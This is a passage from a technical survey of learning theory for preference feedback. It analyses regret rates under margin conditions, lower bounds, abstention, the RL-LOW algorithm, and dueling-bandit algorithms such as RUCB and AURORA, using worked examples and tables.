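This requires the probability density of states to stay above some positive level wherever states occur, so that no region goes almost unsampled. Without that requirement, the best possible rate is N^(−β(1+a)/(d+(2+a)β)). Audibert and Tsybakov prove matching lower bounds for both rates, though the bound for the first rate requires that aβ not exceed d. They conclude that the conversion from squared error is the wrong approach to a problem with a margin.

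The table below compares the exponents for β = 2 and d = 10, omitting logarithms. The columns headed "data" show the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the bound.

| Argument | No margin | Data | α = ½ | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, as published | N^(−1/21) | 2.1 million | N^(−1/14) | 16,384 |
| Sharper split, same estimation rate | N^(−1/14) | 16,384 | N^(−2/21) | 1,448 |
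| Sharper split, benchmark estimation rate | N^(−1/7) | 128 | N^(−4/21) | 38 |
| Best possible for two actions, any density | N^(−1/7) | 128 | N^(−1/4) | 16 |
| Best possible for two actions, density bounded below | N^(−1/7) | 128 | N^(−2/7) | 11.3 |

The fourth row is the fair comparison for Luo and colleagues' setting because they assume only that the states have a density. Moving from the first row to the fourth makes far more difference than adding a margin condition within any row. Most of the extra regret that learning from comparisons appears to add in the published bound therefore comes from the proof. Audibert and Tsybakov obtain the last two rows with local polynomial estimates and with a search over a grid of candidate functions, so neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood would need their own proof.

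### A lower bound from wrongly ordered pairs

Upper bounds leave open whether a cleverer learner could avoid the square root when there is no margin. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound that rules this out. In their construction each state has two actions, and an unknown sign determines which one is better. The regret of a policy that picks one action in each state is then

regret = sum over wrongly ordered pairs of (probability of the state × reward gap).

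A prompt that makes up 1% of traffic and has a gap of 0.1 can add at most 0.001 to the expected regret. Large gaps are soon detected from the data, while choosing the wrong action adds little regret when the gap is tiny. Regret is therefore greatest when the gap is as large as it can be without the learner being able to tell from the data which action is better.

For example, suppose 100 states share half of the total probability equally, ratings are either 0 or 1, and both actions appear equally often in 20,000 ratings. The construction then sets the gaps to about 0.017. Each action in each of these states receives about 50 ratings, whose average has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap is too small to detect reliably. To prove the bound, Lee and colleagues compare two worlds that differ only in the sign of the gap in one state. The datasets from the two worlds are so similar that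 any learner errs on that state with a probability of at least one quarter, averaged over the two worlds. Summing over all the states gives an expected regret of at least 0.002 in the worst case.

In general, let J be the number of unknown signs, let R be the largest reward, and let the rarer action make up a fraction 1/K of the data. The worst-case regret is then at least (R/48)·√(KJ/N). A learner that estimates J separate quantities has a squared error of order J/N, so the exponent ½ is the best possible without a margin. This theorem uses numerical ratings, but the argument also works for comparisons, though with different constants, because a label from a nearly even comparison gives equally little information about the sign.

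The construction breaks any fixed margin condition with a > 0 once N is large, since half of the probability falls on states whose gaps shrink to zero. It can be adapted. Give the J difficult states a gap of t and a total share of C·t^a, and give all the other states a large gap. Each difficult state then appears about N·C·t^a/J times, and its sign stays hidden as long as this number is below roughly 1/t². The largest such t satisfies t^(2+a) ≈ J/N, apart from constants, and the regret is of order

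t · t^a = (J/N)^((1+a)/(2+a)) = (J/N)^(1/(2−α)).

This equals the sharper upper bound when the squared error is J/N. Therefore, the correct exponent for a reward with a fixed number of unknown parameters is 1/(2−α), not 1/(3−2α).

Lee and colleagues also let the true reward lie outside the set of functions that the learner considers. Let ε be the smallest average squared error that any function in the set achieves. The worst-case regret is then at least

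(1/48) · [√(Kε) + R·√(KJ/N)],

and the term with ε does not shrink as data accumulate. It comes from a second group of states, in which every candidate function rates the two actions as equal although one is better. The bound applies even to learners that may return policies unrelated to the candidate functions. But the number of these states grows in proportion to N, so the learner never sees any of them often enough to learn its sign directly. The theorem shows that some problem is this hard at each sample size. It does not show that a particular problem stays this hard forever.

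Misspecification can also be harmless when the candidate functions miss only a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, because that part cancels from every difference between two responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the better of two actions appears mostly with prompts that receive low ratings whatever the response. Fitting the ratings directly makes the worse action look better on every prompt, and more data do not help. Fitting differences within each prompt finds the better action with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data grow.

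### An experiment with ambiguous labels

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of unclear preferences on the simulated problem from their network-size experiment. They selected between 10% and 80% of the training and validation comparisons and redrew the winning probability of each uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. They trained networks of depth 4 and width 64 on this data and measured regret on uncorrupted test data. As the share of redrawn comparisons grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run under both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model.

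The result supports the practical advice to collect clear labels, but it does not test the margin theorem. The redrawn probabilities average one half and do not depend on the state, so each redrawn label is a fair coin flip. If a share m of the comparisons, picked at random, consists of coin flips, every preference gap in the training data shrinks by the factor 1 − m. This changes the constant in the margin condition but not its exponent. The reward difference in this problem follows a sine wave and crosses zero at a steady slope, so the share of close calls is proportional to t and α is ½ at every noise level. The experiment varied neither α nor N, while a test of the theorem would need to vary α and check how quickly regret falls as N grows.

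The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap explains the results more simply. It grows as the inverse square of the gap, so coin flips in 80% of the data multiply it by 25. The choices themselves do not become harder, because the true rewards and the test states stay the same.

Luo and colleagues suggest that engineers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. Removing labels that are pure noise helps. But removing prompts on which two responses really are close in reward changes the training set, not the prompts that users send. Regret and the margin condition are both defined over those prompts, so filtering the training data cannot make the condition hold.

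### Abstaining on close calls

A learner could also decline to choose when the evidence is weak. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study this option for choices between two treatments, such as giving a patient a drug or not. The data record each person's outcome under the treatment they received, not a comparison of the two treatments. When a policy abstains, it earns the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus p, which might represent the value of passing the case to an expert.

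The algorithm splits the data in half. On one half it finds the policy with the best estimated value and keeps every other policy that performs nearly as well. It changes each of these so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half to select the modified policy with the highest estimated value, including bonuses. At no point does it need to estimate the gap between the treatments. With high probability,

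regret ≤ constant × (v·log(n/v) + log(1/δ)) / (p·n·q²),

where n is the number of records, v measures the complexity of the class of policies, q is the smallest probability with which anyone receives either treatment, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Apart from the logarithm, regret falls like 1/n without any margin condition.

Sawarni and colleagues describe the bonus as a synthetic margin. Abstaining means choosing at random between two options, which loses g/2 on average when their rewards differ by g, and receiving a bonus p. It therefore earns more than the better option whenever g is below 2p. In the tides example, if A and B are the only candidates, with rewards of 2 and 1.9, and the bonus is 0.1, abstaining earns 2.05 and the regret on this prompt is -0.05. Abstaining on close calls, which cause the slow rate in the lower bound, thus reduces total regret.

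Sawarni and colleagues guarantee the fast rate only when abstaining is worth more than a coin flip. Otherwise, they guarantee only the usual rate of 1/√n. The bound also grows as the bonus for abstaining, p, shrinks, and when p is about 1/√n, the bound is no better than 1/√n. Regret here compares a policy that can abstain with the best policy that cannot, so part of the improvement comes from giving the learner an extra option.

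A bonus for abstaining may be realistic for a system that can ask a follow-up question or refer a case to a person. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy proved a similar result for classification in 2021. Choosing between two actions from comparisons is a classification problem, so abstention can replace the margin condition there too, with regret measured in preference units. If a system must always give one of its candidate responses, its regret still depends on how many of its prompts have best candidates with nearly equal rewards.

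## How fast can regret fall when every gap is large, and can a smooth reward have such gaps?

Suppose that a system never faces a close call, because the best action in every state leads by at least some fixed amount g. Under such a uniform gap, regret can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. One state with two actions is enough to see why. The learner compares the actions n times and picks the one that wins more often. The better action wins each comparison with probability ½ + ε, where ε is the preference gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse action comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−2nε²). If the reward gap is Δ, then

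regret ≤ Δ · exp(−2nε²).

For A against C in the tides example, ε is 0.231, so every 22 extra comparisons divide the bound by ten. For A against B, ε is only 0.025, and the same reduction takes about 1,850 comparisons. When gaps are small, ε is about Δ/4, so the exponent is proportional to nΔ².

### The RL-LOW algorithm

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, extend this calculation to many states and actions. They keep the linear reward of Zhu and colleagues and the Bradley-Terry model, but assume finitely many states with a single best action in each. They also assume that every reward lies between −L and L for a known L, and that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as n grows.

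Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), first computes how often one response beat the other in each compared pair. Since rewards differ by at most 2L, every true winning probability lies between σ(−2L) and σ(2L), and the algorithm moves any win rate outside this range to the nearer end. It then takes the logarithm of the odds to estimate the reward difference for each pair. Without the clipping, this estimate would be infinite whenever one response won every comparison.

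The learner also needs reward differences for pairs that labellers rarely or never compared. RL-LOW writes the feature difference of such a pair as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs, and applies the same weights to the log-odds. Usually many sets of weights would work. The algorithm picks the set with the smallest value of

sum over compared pairs of (weight² / share of the comparisons),

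because the log-odds of a pair with few comparisons are noisy and deserve little weight. Chen and Tan call these weights locally optimal because each target pair has its own set. Finally, RL-LOW returns the action whose estimated reward is at least as high as that of every other action in the state. Such an action always exists, since the estimate for A over B plus the estimate for B over C equals the estimate for A over C.

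The formula for the weights implies that all the estimates come from one least-squares fit of the log-odds to the feature differences, in which each pair counts in proportion to its number of comparisons. The smallest value of the sum, called the variance proxy γ, is the square of the coverage factor from the analysis of linear rewards, for the difference between the two actions' features. The variance of the estimated reward difference is at most a constant times γ/n.

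### How hard a problem is

RL-LOW can choose a worse action over the best one only if its estimate of their reward difference is off by at least the gap Δ. The probability of such an error is at most about exp(−c·nΔ²/γ), where c is a constant. As n grows, the action with the smallest Δ²/γ dominates the regret. Chen and Tan therefore define the hardness of a problem as

H = the largest value of γ/Δ² over all states and all actions except the best,

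and prove that, for large enough n,

expected simple regret ≤ exp(−n/(C·H)).

Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have unrelated features, so that comparing A with B provides no information about C. Half of the data compare A with B, and A wins 53 of 100 comparisons. The other half compare B with C, and B wins 71 of 100. The log-odds are 0.12 and 0.90. Because no data compare A with C directly, RL-LOW has to add these two differences to estimate A's lead over C. The sum is 1.02, and RL-LOW returns A. If A had won only 48 of the 100 comparisons with B, RL-LOW would have returned B.

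The variance proxy is 1/½ = 2 for A against B. For A against C it is 1/½ + 1/½ = 4, because the estimate for A against C contains the noise of both comparisons. The table gives H for three choices of the gaps, and A is the best response in all three.

| Gap of B | Gap of C | 2/gap² for B | 4/gap² for C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

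The first row uses the rewards from the tides example, where B is the hardest action to rule out. In the third row, C is harder to rule out than B, despite its larger gap, because nobody compared it directly with A. Moving comparisons to the difficult pair has limited benefit. In the first row, the best split uses 99% of the data to compare A with B, which lowers H from 200 to about 101. The person collecting the data would have to know the gaps in advance to choose that split.

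### Whether another algorithm could do better

A lower bound for a single problem is impossible, since an algorithm that always returns A has no regret wherever A is best. Chen and Tan instead give each problem a twin with the same features and the same compared pairs, but with different reward weights. In the twin, the action that was hardest to rule out beats the old best action by as much as it trailed before. They choose the new weights so that the label probabilities change as little as possible. The twin's hardness is of the same order, and a dataset of size n often cannot distinguish the two problems. For every algorithm and large enough n,

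regret on the problem + regret on its twin ≥ exp(−n/(C′·H)).

The theorem covers problems in which one action in one state is harder to rule out than all others by a constant factor. The first row of the table qualifies, with 200 against 4, but the other two rows are too evenly balanced. Such problems exist for every value of H, so no algorithm can replace H with a smaller power of H on all problems. The two bounds match less closely in how they depend on the range of rewards. In the proofs, C grows and C′ shrinks exponentially with L, so the bounds determine the exponent well only when rewards have a modest range.

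An exponential rate does not contradict the n^(−1/2) lower bounds for the worst case, because the hard problems behind them have gaps that shrink like 1/√n as the data grow. Each action contributes at most about Δ·exp(−c·nΔ²/γ) to the regret in its state. This expression is largest when Δ is close to √(γ/n), and its value there is also of order √(γ/n). Chen and Tan use this to prove that the expected regret of RL-LOW is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) for every n, whatever the gaps. (Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method has an extra factor of √(log n) when its guarantee is converted into an expectation.)

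### Conditions on the data

Log-odds are a curved function of the win rate, so their average differs slightly from the true reward difference even though the win rate is unbiased. The proof of the exponential bound works only when n is large enough to bring this bias below half of every gap, and the required n grows quickly as the gaps shrink or L increases.

The comparisons must also cover enough feature differences that the difference between any two actions in the same state is a weighted sum of them. Otherwise, a second reward function exists that gives every recorded label the same probability but makes a different action best. Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm's regret can approach zero under both reward functions.

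Connection through a vanishing share of the data is not enough either. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, only one of the n comparisons determined one feature's weight. That comparison is 1/n of the data, so a variance proxy equals n, and n/H never exceeds 1 however large the dataset. Because H covers every action, a rarely compared bad action can make a problem hard for RL-LOW, though not for a pessimistic learner.

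Chen and Tan also make the algorithm differentially private by adding random noise to the win rates, so that its output reveals little about any one person's label. This noise shrinks faster than the sampling error as n grows, so for large datasets the exponent is still of order n/H.

In a simulation with two states, ten actions and five features, RL-LOW had higher regret than the pessimistic method on small datasets and lower regret beyond about 150 comparisons. Chen and Tan regard this as support for their theory, but the simulation provides little evidence about exponential decay. The smallest gap was 0.05, and the average variance proxy over the compared pairs always equals the number of features, which is 5 here. At 150 comparisons, n/H would typically be below 0.1, so the bound exp(−n/(C·H)) had barely started to fall.

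### Why a small average error does not give an exponential rate

A uniform gap also improves the bounds based on squared error, but much less. If every gap is at least g, the earlier argument for clear states applies everywhere and gives

regret ≤ 2Q/g,

where Q is the squared error. For a linear reward, Q is of order 1/n, so this bound falls only like 1/n. Luo and colleagues describe the limit α = 1 as the noiseless case, which is misleading, because a uniform gap leaves the labels noisy. With a gap of 1 in every state, the best action still loses 27% of its comparisons with the second-best.

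The average error can be small even when the errors in a few states are large. Suppose that every gap is 0.1 and the average squared error in the reward difference is 0.0001. The estimates could be perfect in 99% of states and off by just over 0.1 in the other 1%, where the learner would choose wrongly. The regret would be about 0.001. To prove an exponential rate, one has to show that a large error is extremely unlikely in each state separately.

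Audibert and Tsybakov analyze the case of two classes, which corresponds to two actions. If every preference gap exceeds some t₀, the excess error rate is at most the probability that the estimated winning probability in a random state is wrong by more than t₀. Their local polynomial estimator uses the labels of all states within distance h of the given state, so its bias is at most of order h^β. If t₀ is larger than this bias, the probability that the estimate in any given state is wrong by t₀ or more is at most a constant times exp(−c·n·h^d·t₀²).

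Normally h has to shrink as data accumulate so that the bias vanishes. With a uniform gap, h can stay fixed at any value that keeps the bias below t₀, because the learner only has to determine whether the winning probability is above or below one half. Regret then falls exponentially in n for any smoothness β > 0.

The exponent can be tiny, though. Keeping the bias below t₀ requires h to be about t₀^(1/β), which makes the exponent proportional to n·t₀^(2+d/β). For β = 2, d = 10 and t₀ = 0.1, this is n/10,000,000, so ignoring constants, exponential decay would start only after ten million comparisons.

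This result, like the faster of Audibert and Tsybakov's two rates under a margin condition, requires a density of states bounded below, so that every state has labels nearby. They contrast it with a lower bound by Massart and Nédélec for problems that restrict only the shape of the region where each class is more likely. For those problems, the best possible rate is (log n)/n, even with a uniform gap. Part of the reason is that a region with probability 1/n is missing from the data more than a third of the time, and a gap alone does not help the learner in that region.

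### Smooth rewards create close calls

An exponential rate for a smooth reward thus needs a uniform gap, but smoothness can make such a gap impossible. With two actions, let f(s) be the reward of the first minus the reward of the second in state s. Suppose f is continuous, the states form a connected set, and each action is best in some state. Then f is positive in one state and negative in another, so it must be zero somewhere, and the gap there is zero. With more actions, the same argument applies to the reward of one action minus the highest reward among the others.

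A single tie is harmless by itself because it has probability zero, but the states around it also have small gaps. If f is Lipschitz with slope at most M, every state within a distance t/M of the tie has a gap of at most t. On a line where the density of states is at least c, those states make up a share of at least 2ct/M for small t. The margin condition allows a share of at most C·t^a. Both bounds can hold for all small t only if a ≤ 1, which means α ≤ ½.

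For example, let the states be uniform on [0, 1] and let the reward difference be f(s) = 2s − 1. The second action is best below ½ and the first is best above it. The gap is at most t when s lies within t/2 of ½, so the share of such states is t and the exponent is a = 1. Making the reward difference ten times steeper divides the share by ten but leaves the exponent unchanged. The next table compares other reward differences that cross zero at s = ½.

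| Reward difference | Share with gap at most t | a | α | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s − 1 | t | 1 | ½ | Lipschitz |
| (2s − 1)³ | t^(1/3) | 1/3 | ¼ | Lipschitz |
| √\|2s − 1\| with the sign of 2s − 1 | t² | 2 | 2/3 | Hölder, β = ½ |
| −1 below ½, +1 from ½ upwards | 0 for t < 1 | any | up to 1 | discontinuous |

A Lipschitz reward that crosses zero gradually creates more near-ties between actions, but no Lipschitz reward can cross steeply enough for a to exceed 1. The square root achieves a larger a only because its slope is infinite at ½.

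Audibert and Tsybakov state the general limit for a winning probability that is Hölder smooth with exponent β and a density of states that is bounded above and below. If a·min(1, β) exceeds 1, the winning probability cannot cross one half in the interior of the region where states occur. A crossing there requires a ≤ 1 when β ≥ 1, and a ≤ 1/β when β < 1. The same limit holds for rewards, because the logistic link preserves both the smoothness and the exponent a.

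The proof is in a 2005 preprint of their paper, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*. In d dimensions, the proof uses about t^(−(d−1)) paths, spaced about t apart, from a region where one class is more likely to a region where the other is. By continuity, each path passes through a state with a small but nonzero gap. If the function is Lipschitz, all states in a ball of radius proportional to t around that state also have nonzero gaps of at most t. Each ball has a probability of at least order t^d, so the balls together have a probability of at least order t^(−(d−1)) · t^d = t, whatever the dimension. Since the balls contain no exact ties, exempting ties from the margin condition doesn't raise the limit.

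The best possible value of α is therefore ½ for a Lipschitz reward whose best action changes inside a well-sampled region. For β ≥ 1, the regret exponent under these conditions is at most 2β/(d+2β), the benchmark exponent for squared error, so regret decays far more slowly than exponentially.

### Which problems escape the limit

A smooth reward can have a uniform gap if the states form separate clusters. If a corridor with no states separates the region where one action is best from the region where the other is, the reward can change sign inside the corridor without any state having a small gap. In the example with f(s) = 2s − 1, removing all states between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves a gap of at least 0.2 at every remaining state. In general, a gap of g on both sides requires a corridor at least 2g/M wide. Audibert and Tsybakov show that such a corridor is sufficient for smoothness and a uniform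 gap to hold together, and believe that the condition is close to necessary. Prompts on unrelated topics might form such clusters, but a range of prompts that gradually shifts from one best answer to another would not.

The limit also disappears if one action is best everywhere. For example, a reward difference of s + 0.5 on [0, 1] is smooth and never falls below 0.5. The learner's task is then much easier, because it only needs to find one action to use in every state. Even an isolated tie has little effect on regret in high dimensions. In an example by Audibert and Tsybakov, states are uniform on a d-dimensional ball and the preference gap grows with the squared distance from the centre. The gap is at most t only within a distance of order √t from the centre, so the share of states with such a small gap is of order t^(d/2). In ten dimensions the exponent a is 5, and with enough smoothness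 regret can fall faster than 1/n. Their theorem rules out such rates when the best action changes in the interior.

States may also be rare, but not absent, near the boundary. If their density on [0, 1] is proportional to |2s − 1|^b, the share of states with a gap of at most t is t^(1+b), so a = 1 + b. Luo and colleagues' theorem combines a Hölder reward with any α below 1, and these assumptions are compatible because the theorem requires only that a density exists. But α = 0.9 means a = 9, and in this example only 0.2% of states would have a gap below 0.5. Fewer states near the boundary also means fewer comparisons there, so the slower of Audibert and Tsybakov's two rates applies. That rate approaches 1/n as a grows but is never faster.

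Chen and Tan's setting avoids this problem differently, by having finitely many states. The smallest gap is then positive if every state has a single best action, but it can be tiny when there are many states and the reward is smooth. For example, suppose [0, 1] is divided into an even number S of equal intervals, with one state at the midpoint of each, and the reward difference is again 2s − 1. The two states nearest to ½ then have a gap of only 1/S. Suppose also that the comparisons cover all states equally. If the learner knows that the reward difference is linear in s, the variance proxy at those two states is about 1, so H is about S². If the states instead have unrelated features, each state gets 1/S of the data, so the variance proxy is S and H is S³.

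With 1,000 states, H is about a million in the linear case and a billion in the unrelated case. The exponential bound becomes useful only when n is much larger than H. Until then, regret in the linear case falls roughly as 1/n, as it would if s could take any value between 0 and 1.

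## How do gaps set the regret of a learner that chooses which actions to compare?

When a learner chooses which actions to compare, every pair it shows to a user adds to its cumulative regret. The simplest version of this problem is the K-armed dueling bandit, which has a single state and K actions. If the actions have rewards, the best one is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it wins more than half of its comparisons with each other action. A Condorcet winner can exist even without rewards, for instance when one action beats all the others but the others beat each other in a cycle.

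### Two actions

Suppose the learner uses the explore-then-exploit strategy on two actions. As in the offline case, the worse action is ahead after n comparisons with probability at most exp(−2nε²), where ε is the preference gap. An error probability of 1/T is low enough, and the learner reaches it after

n = log T / (2ε²)

comparisons. Each comparison costs half the reward gap Δ, because one of the two actions shown is the best one. The risk of a wrong final choice adds at most Δ to the expected regret. Altogether,

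expected regret ≤ Δ·log T / (4ε²) + Δ.

When the gap Δ is small, ε is about Δ/4, and the main term becomes 4·log T/Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons but halves the regret from each, so total regret doubles.

The learner does not know ε, so it cannot compute n in advance. It can stop as soon as one action's win rate exceeds ½ by more than √(log T/n), where n is now the number of comparisons so far. The worse action passes this test in any given round with probability at most 1/T², so the probability that it passes in at least one of T rounds is at most 1/T. The threshold shrinks to ε after log T/ε² comparisons, so the learner typically needs about twice as many comparisons as it would if it knew ε.

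The table shows the calculation with a known gap for T = 1,000,000 rounds.

| Reward gap | Preference gap | Comparisons needed | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.099 | 709 | 142 |
| 0.04 | 0.010 | 69,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.0105 | 0.0026 | 1,000,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 6,900,000 | 2,000 |

With a gap of 0.4, the learner determines which action is better in less than 0.1% of the rounds. Extending the horizon to ten million rounds would raise its regret only from 142 to 166. With a gap of 0.004, the learner would need 6.9 million comparisons but has only a million rounds. If it compares the two actions in every round, there is still about a 2% chance that the worse one leads at the end. But each round adds only 0.002 to the regret, so the total is 2,000, less than for a gap of 0.0105.

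Regret is therefore greatest for intermediate gaps. It is at most about the smaller of TΔ/2, the regret from comparing in every round, and 4·log T/Δ, the regret from learning the order of the actions. Both equal √(2T·log T) when Δ = √(8·log T/T).

No learner can improve on this by more than the logarithm for all gaps at once. If the gap is about 1/√T, even T comparisons leave a substantial probability of getting the order wrong. So if two problems differ only in which action is better, the learner must show the worse action in a sizeable share of the rounds on at least one of them, and its regret there is about T × 1/√T = √T.

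### Many actions

With K actions, the learner has to rule out K − 1 of them. If it rules out each one by comparing it with the best action, the total regret is the sum of the regret from each. For the four tides responses and a million rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 550 for B, 65 for C and 71 for D. The near-best response B causes most of the regret, although showing D once adds fifty times as much regret as showing B once.

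However, the learner does not know which action is best. If it tested all K(K−1)/2 pairs, its regret would grow like K²·log T. Much of the theory is about replacing K² with K under weak assumptions. The papers below measure regret in preference gaps, so ε_i denotes the preference gap of action i, and ε_min the smallest gap.

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, compares one reference action with the others. It discards the actions that lose to the reference, and an action that beats the reference replaces it. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 2012 journal version of Yue and colleagues' paper bounds the expected regret by a constant times K·log T/ε_min and proves a matching lower bound.

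The upper bound assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If action i ranks above j and j ranks above k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Any reward with an increasing link function satisfies this condition, because the reward difference between i and k is the sum of the other two. Real preferences often violate the condition. A later algorithm, Beat the Mean, relaxes it by a factor γ, but its regret bound contains γ⁷. In Zoghi and colleagues' search-engine experiments, γ was 4.85 for 16 ranking methods and 47.3 for 64, so γ⁷ was about 63,000 and 500 billion.

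Zoghi and colleagues assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. Their algorithm, RUCB (relative upper confidence bound), doesn't need to know T. For each pair, it computes an optimistic winning probability by adding √(α·log(t)/n) to the observed win rate, where t is the current round, n is the number of times the learner has compared the pair, and α is a constant above ½. RUCB then picks a champion, an action whose optimistic probability is at least ½ against every other action. The challenger is the action with the highest optimistic probability of beating the champion. The champion is also a candidate for challenger, with its probability of beating itself set to ½, so RUCB compares an action with itself only when no other action could plausibly beat it.

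RUCB limits how often it compares two losers. Suppose that i is the champion and j the challenger. For i to be champion, it must still be plausible that j beats i no more than half the time. Since RUCB chose j as challenger over the Condorcet winner, which beats i with probability ½ + ε_i, it must also be plausible that j beats i with at least that probability. The range of plausible values for this pair is therefore at least ε_i wide. After n comparisons of the pair, its width is 2√(α·log t/n), so n cannot exceed 4α·log t/ε_i². Because any pair might be compared this many times, the original regret bound grew like K²·log T. A revised version from 2014 makes a random choice at one step and achieves a bound that grows like K·log T.

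### When it pays to compare two losers

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, find the best possible constant in front of log T. Their lower bound covers every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all problems with a Condorcet winner. To rule out action i by comparing it only with an action j that beats it, such a learner needs about

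log T / d(p_ij, ½)

comparisons, where p_ij is the probability that i beats j and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish two probabilities. If j beats i with probability ½ + ε, then d is about 2ε² for small ε, which gives the same count as in the two-action case. Each comparison costs (ε_i + ε_j)/2. For every loser, the cheapest opponent is the one that minimises the product of the count and the cost, and adding up these minimum products gives the lower bound on regret.

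A learner can sometimes rule out an action with less regret by comparing it with an action other than the Condorcet winner. In an example by Komiyama and colleagues, action 1 beats each of the other three 60% of the time. Among those three, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. The following values are for ruling out action 2 when T is a million.

| Opponent of action 2 | Comparisons | Cost of each | Regret |
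|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, the Condorcet winner | 686 | 0.05 | 34 |
| Action 4, another loser | 38 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

Showing two losers adds twice as much regret per comparison, but the learner needs only about one eighteenth as many comparisons. Komiyama and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a short initial phase to estimate which opponent rules out each action with the least regret. They prove that the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound, including the constant.

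This advantage disappears when the actions have rewards. Strong stochastic transitivity then means that the Condorcet winner beats each loser more often than any other opponent does, and showing the winner adds no regret. The same can be true of real data without exact transitivity. In a comparison of six ranking methods for a search engine, the fourth method lost slightly more often to the second (55%) than to the best (54%), but comparing each loser with the best method was still the way to rule it out with the least regret. With 16 ranking methods from a Microsoft dataset, choosing the opponents that minimize regret would have reduced it by less than 1.2% on average.

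### Problems with states

When each round brings a new state, the learner needs a way to apply what it learned in earlier states. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner has a class of candidate functions, one of which gives the true reward differences. The learner shows two actions in every round but can choose whether to ask which one the person prefers. Query complexity is the number of times it asks.

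The algorithm AURORA keeps every candidate function that fits the labels so far. In each state, it lists the actions that at least one of these functions rates best. If the list has only one action, AURORA pairs that action with itself and does not ask for a label. Otherwise, it picks two actions from the list and asks for a label. It picks them uniformly at random at first, then begins to favour actions with high estimated rewards once the functions' disagreements add up to about √(KT).

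Suppose that in every state the best action is unique and leads by at least Δ. If the list still contains a second action, some remaining function rates that action at least as high as the best one, although its true reward is lower by at least Δ. The remaining functions therefore disagree by at least Δ about this pair, and a label helps to resolve the disagreement. The number of times this can happen depends on the eluder dimension m of the class. This is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each new one can still be a surprise, because two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier comparisons differ by more than a set amount on the next. With high probability, and apart from logarithms,

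regret ≤ min{ √(KTβ), K²β²m/Δ },

queries ≤ min{ T, K³β³m²/Δ² }.

The factor β measures how hard it is to predict labels with the class. Regret here sums the losses of both actions, so it is twice the measure used so far. AURORA does not need Δ as an input and achieves the smaller of the two regret bounds.

Sekhari and colleagues summarise the gap-dependent regret as m/Δ, which leaves out K and β. For a linear reward with d features, β and m are both proportional to d, apart from logarithms, so the full expression is K²d³/Δ. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with four actions, ten features and a gap of 0.4, this expression falls below √(KTβ) only after about 40 million rounds. The query bound also exceeds T until then.

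They also prove that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. A further lower bound shows that any algorithm whose regret never exceeds this order has regret of order K/Δ and makes order K/Δ² queries on some problem with gap Δ = √(K/T). At that gap, K/Δ equals √(KT) and K/Δ² equals T. The result therefore confirms that the upper bound switches between its two parts at the right gap as T grows, but it gives little information about problems whose gap stays fixed.

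Smoothness affects the bound through the eluder dimension m, which is small for linear rewards. If the learner knows only that the reward is Lipschitz in a d-dimensional state, the reward could have a separate bump of height Δ in every region of width about Δ, so m is at least of order Δ^(−d). For a gap of 0.1 and ten dimensions, this is ten billion. A uniform gap then gives a bound that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors, but is too large to be useful.

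### When some states are close calls

AURORA also has a regret guarantee when there is no uniform gap. Let T_ε now be the number of rounds in which the reward gap is at most ε. For any ε, regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most T_ε·β + K²β²m/ε, and the √(KTβ) bound still applies. Sekhari and colleagues note that T_ε is small under conditions such as Tsybakov's, the margin condition used in the offline analysis.

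How much this helps depends on the exponent a in that condition. If states are drawn at random and their gaps satisfy the condition, T_ε is about T·ε^a. When β and m do not depend on ε, the two terms balance at ε = T^(−1/(1+a)), and the bound is of order T^(1/(1+a)). This improves on √T only if a exceeds 1. But a cannot exceed 1 for a Lipschitz reward whose best action changes inside a well-sampled region, so in that common case the theorem does not improve on the worst-case rate.

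The bound is probably weak because it counts a constant amount of regret for every close call, although with two actions a mistake on a close call loses at most ε. If the rest of the proof still worked with ε in place of that constant, the bound would be of order T·ε^(1+a) + 1/ε. Choosing ε to balance the two terms would give T^(1/(2+a)), which for a = 1 and a million rounds is 100 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants.

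### Fewer queries with linear rewards

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the regret's dependence on the number of actions when rewards are linear. Their algorithm, APPO (active proximal policy optimization), picks one action uniformly at random as a baseline. It estimates how much each other action's reward differs from the baseline's, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and selects the action with the highest total. If the uncertainty about this pair is below a threshold Γ, APPO shows the pair without asking for a label. Otherwise it draws the first action from a gradually updated policy and asks for a label.

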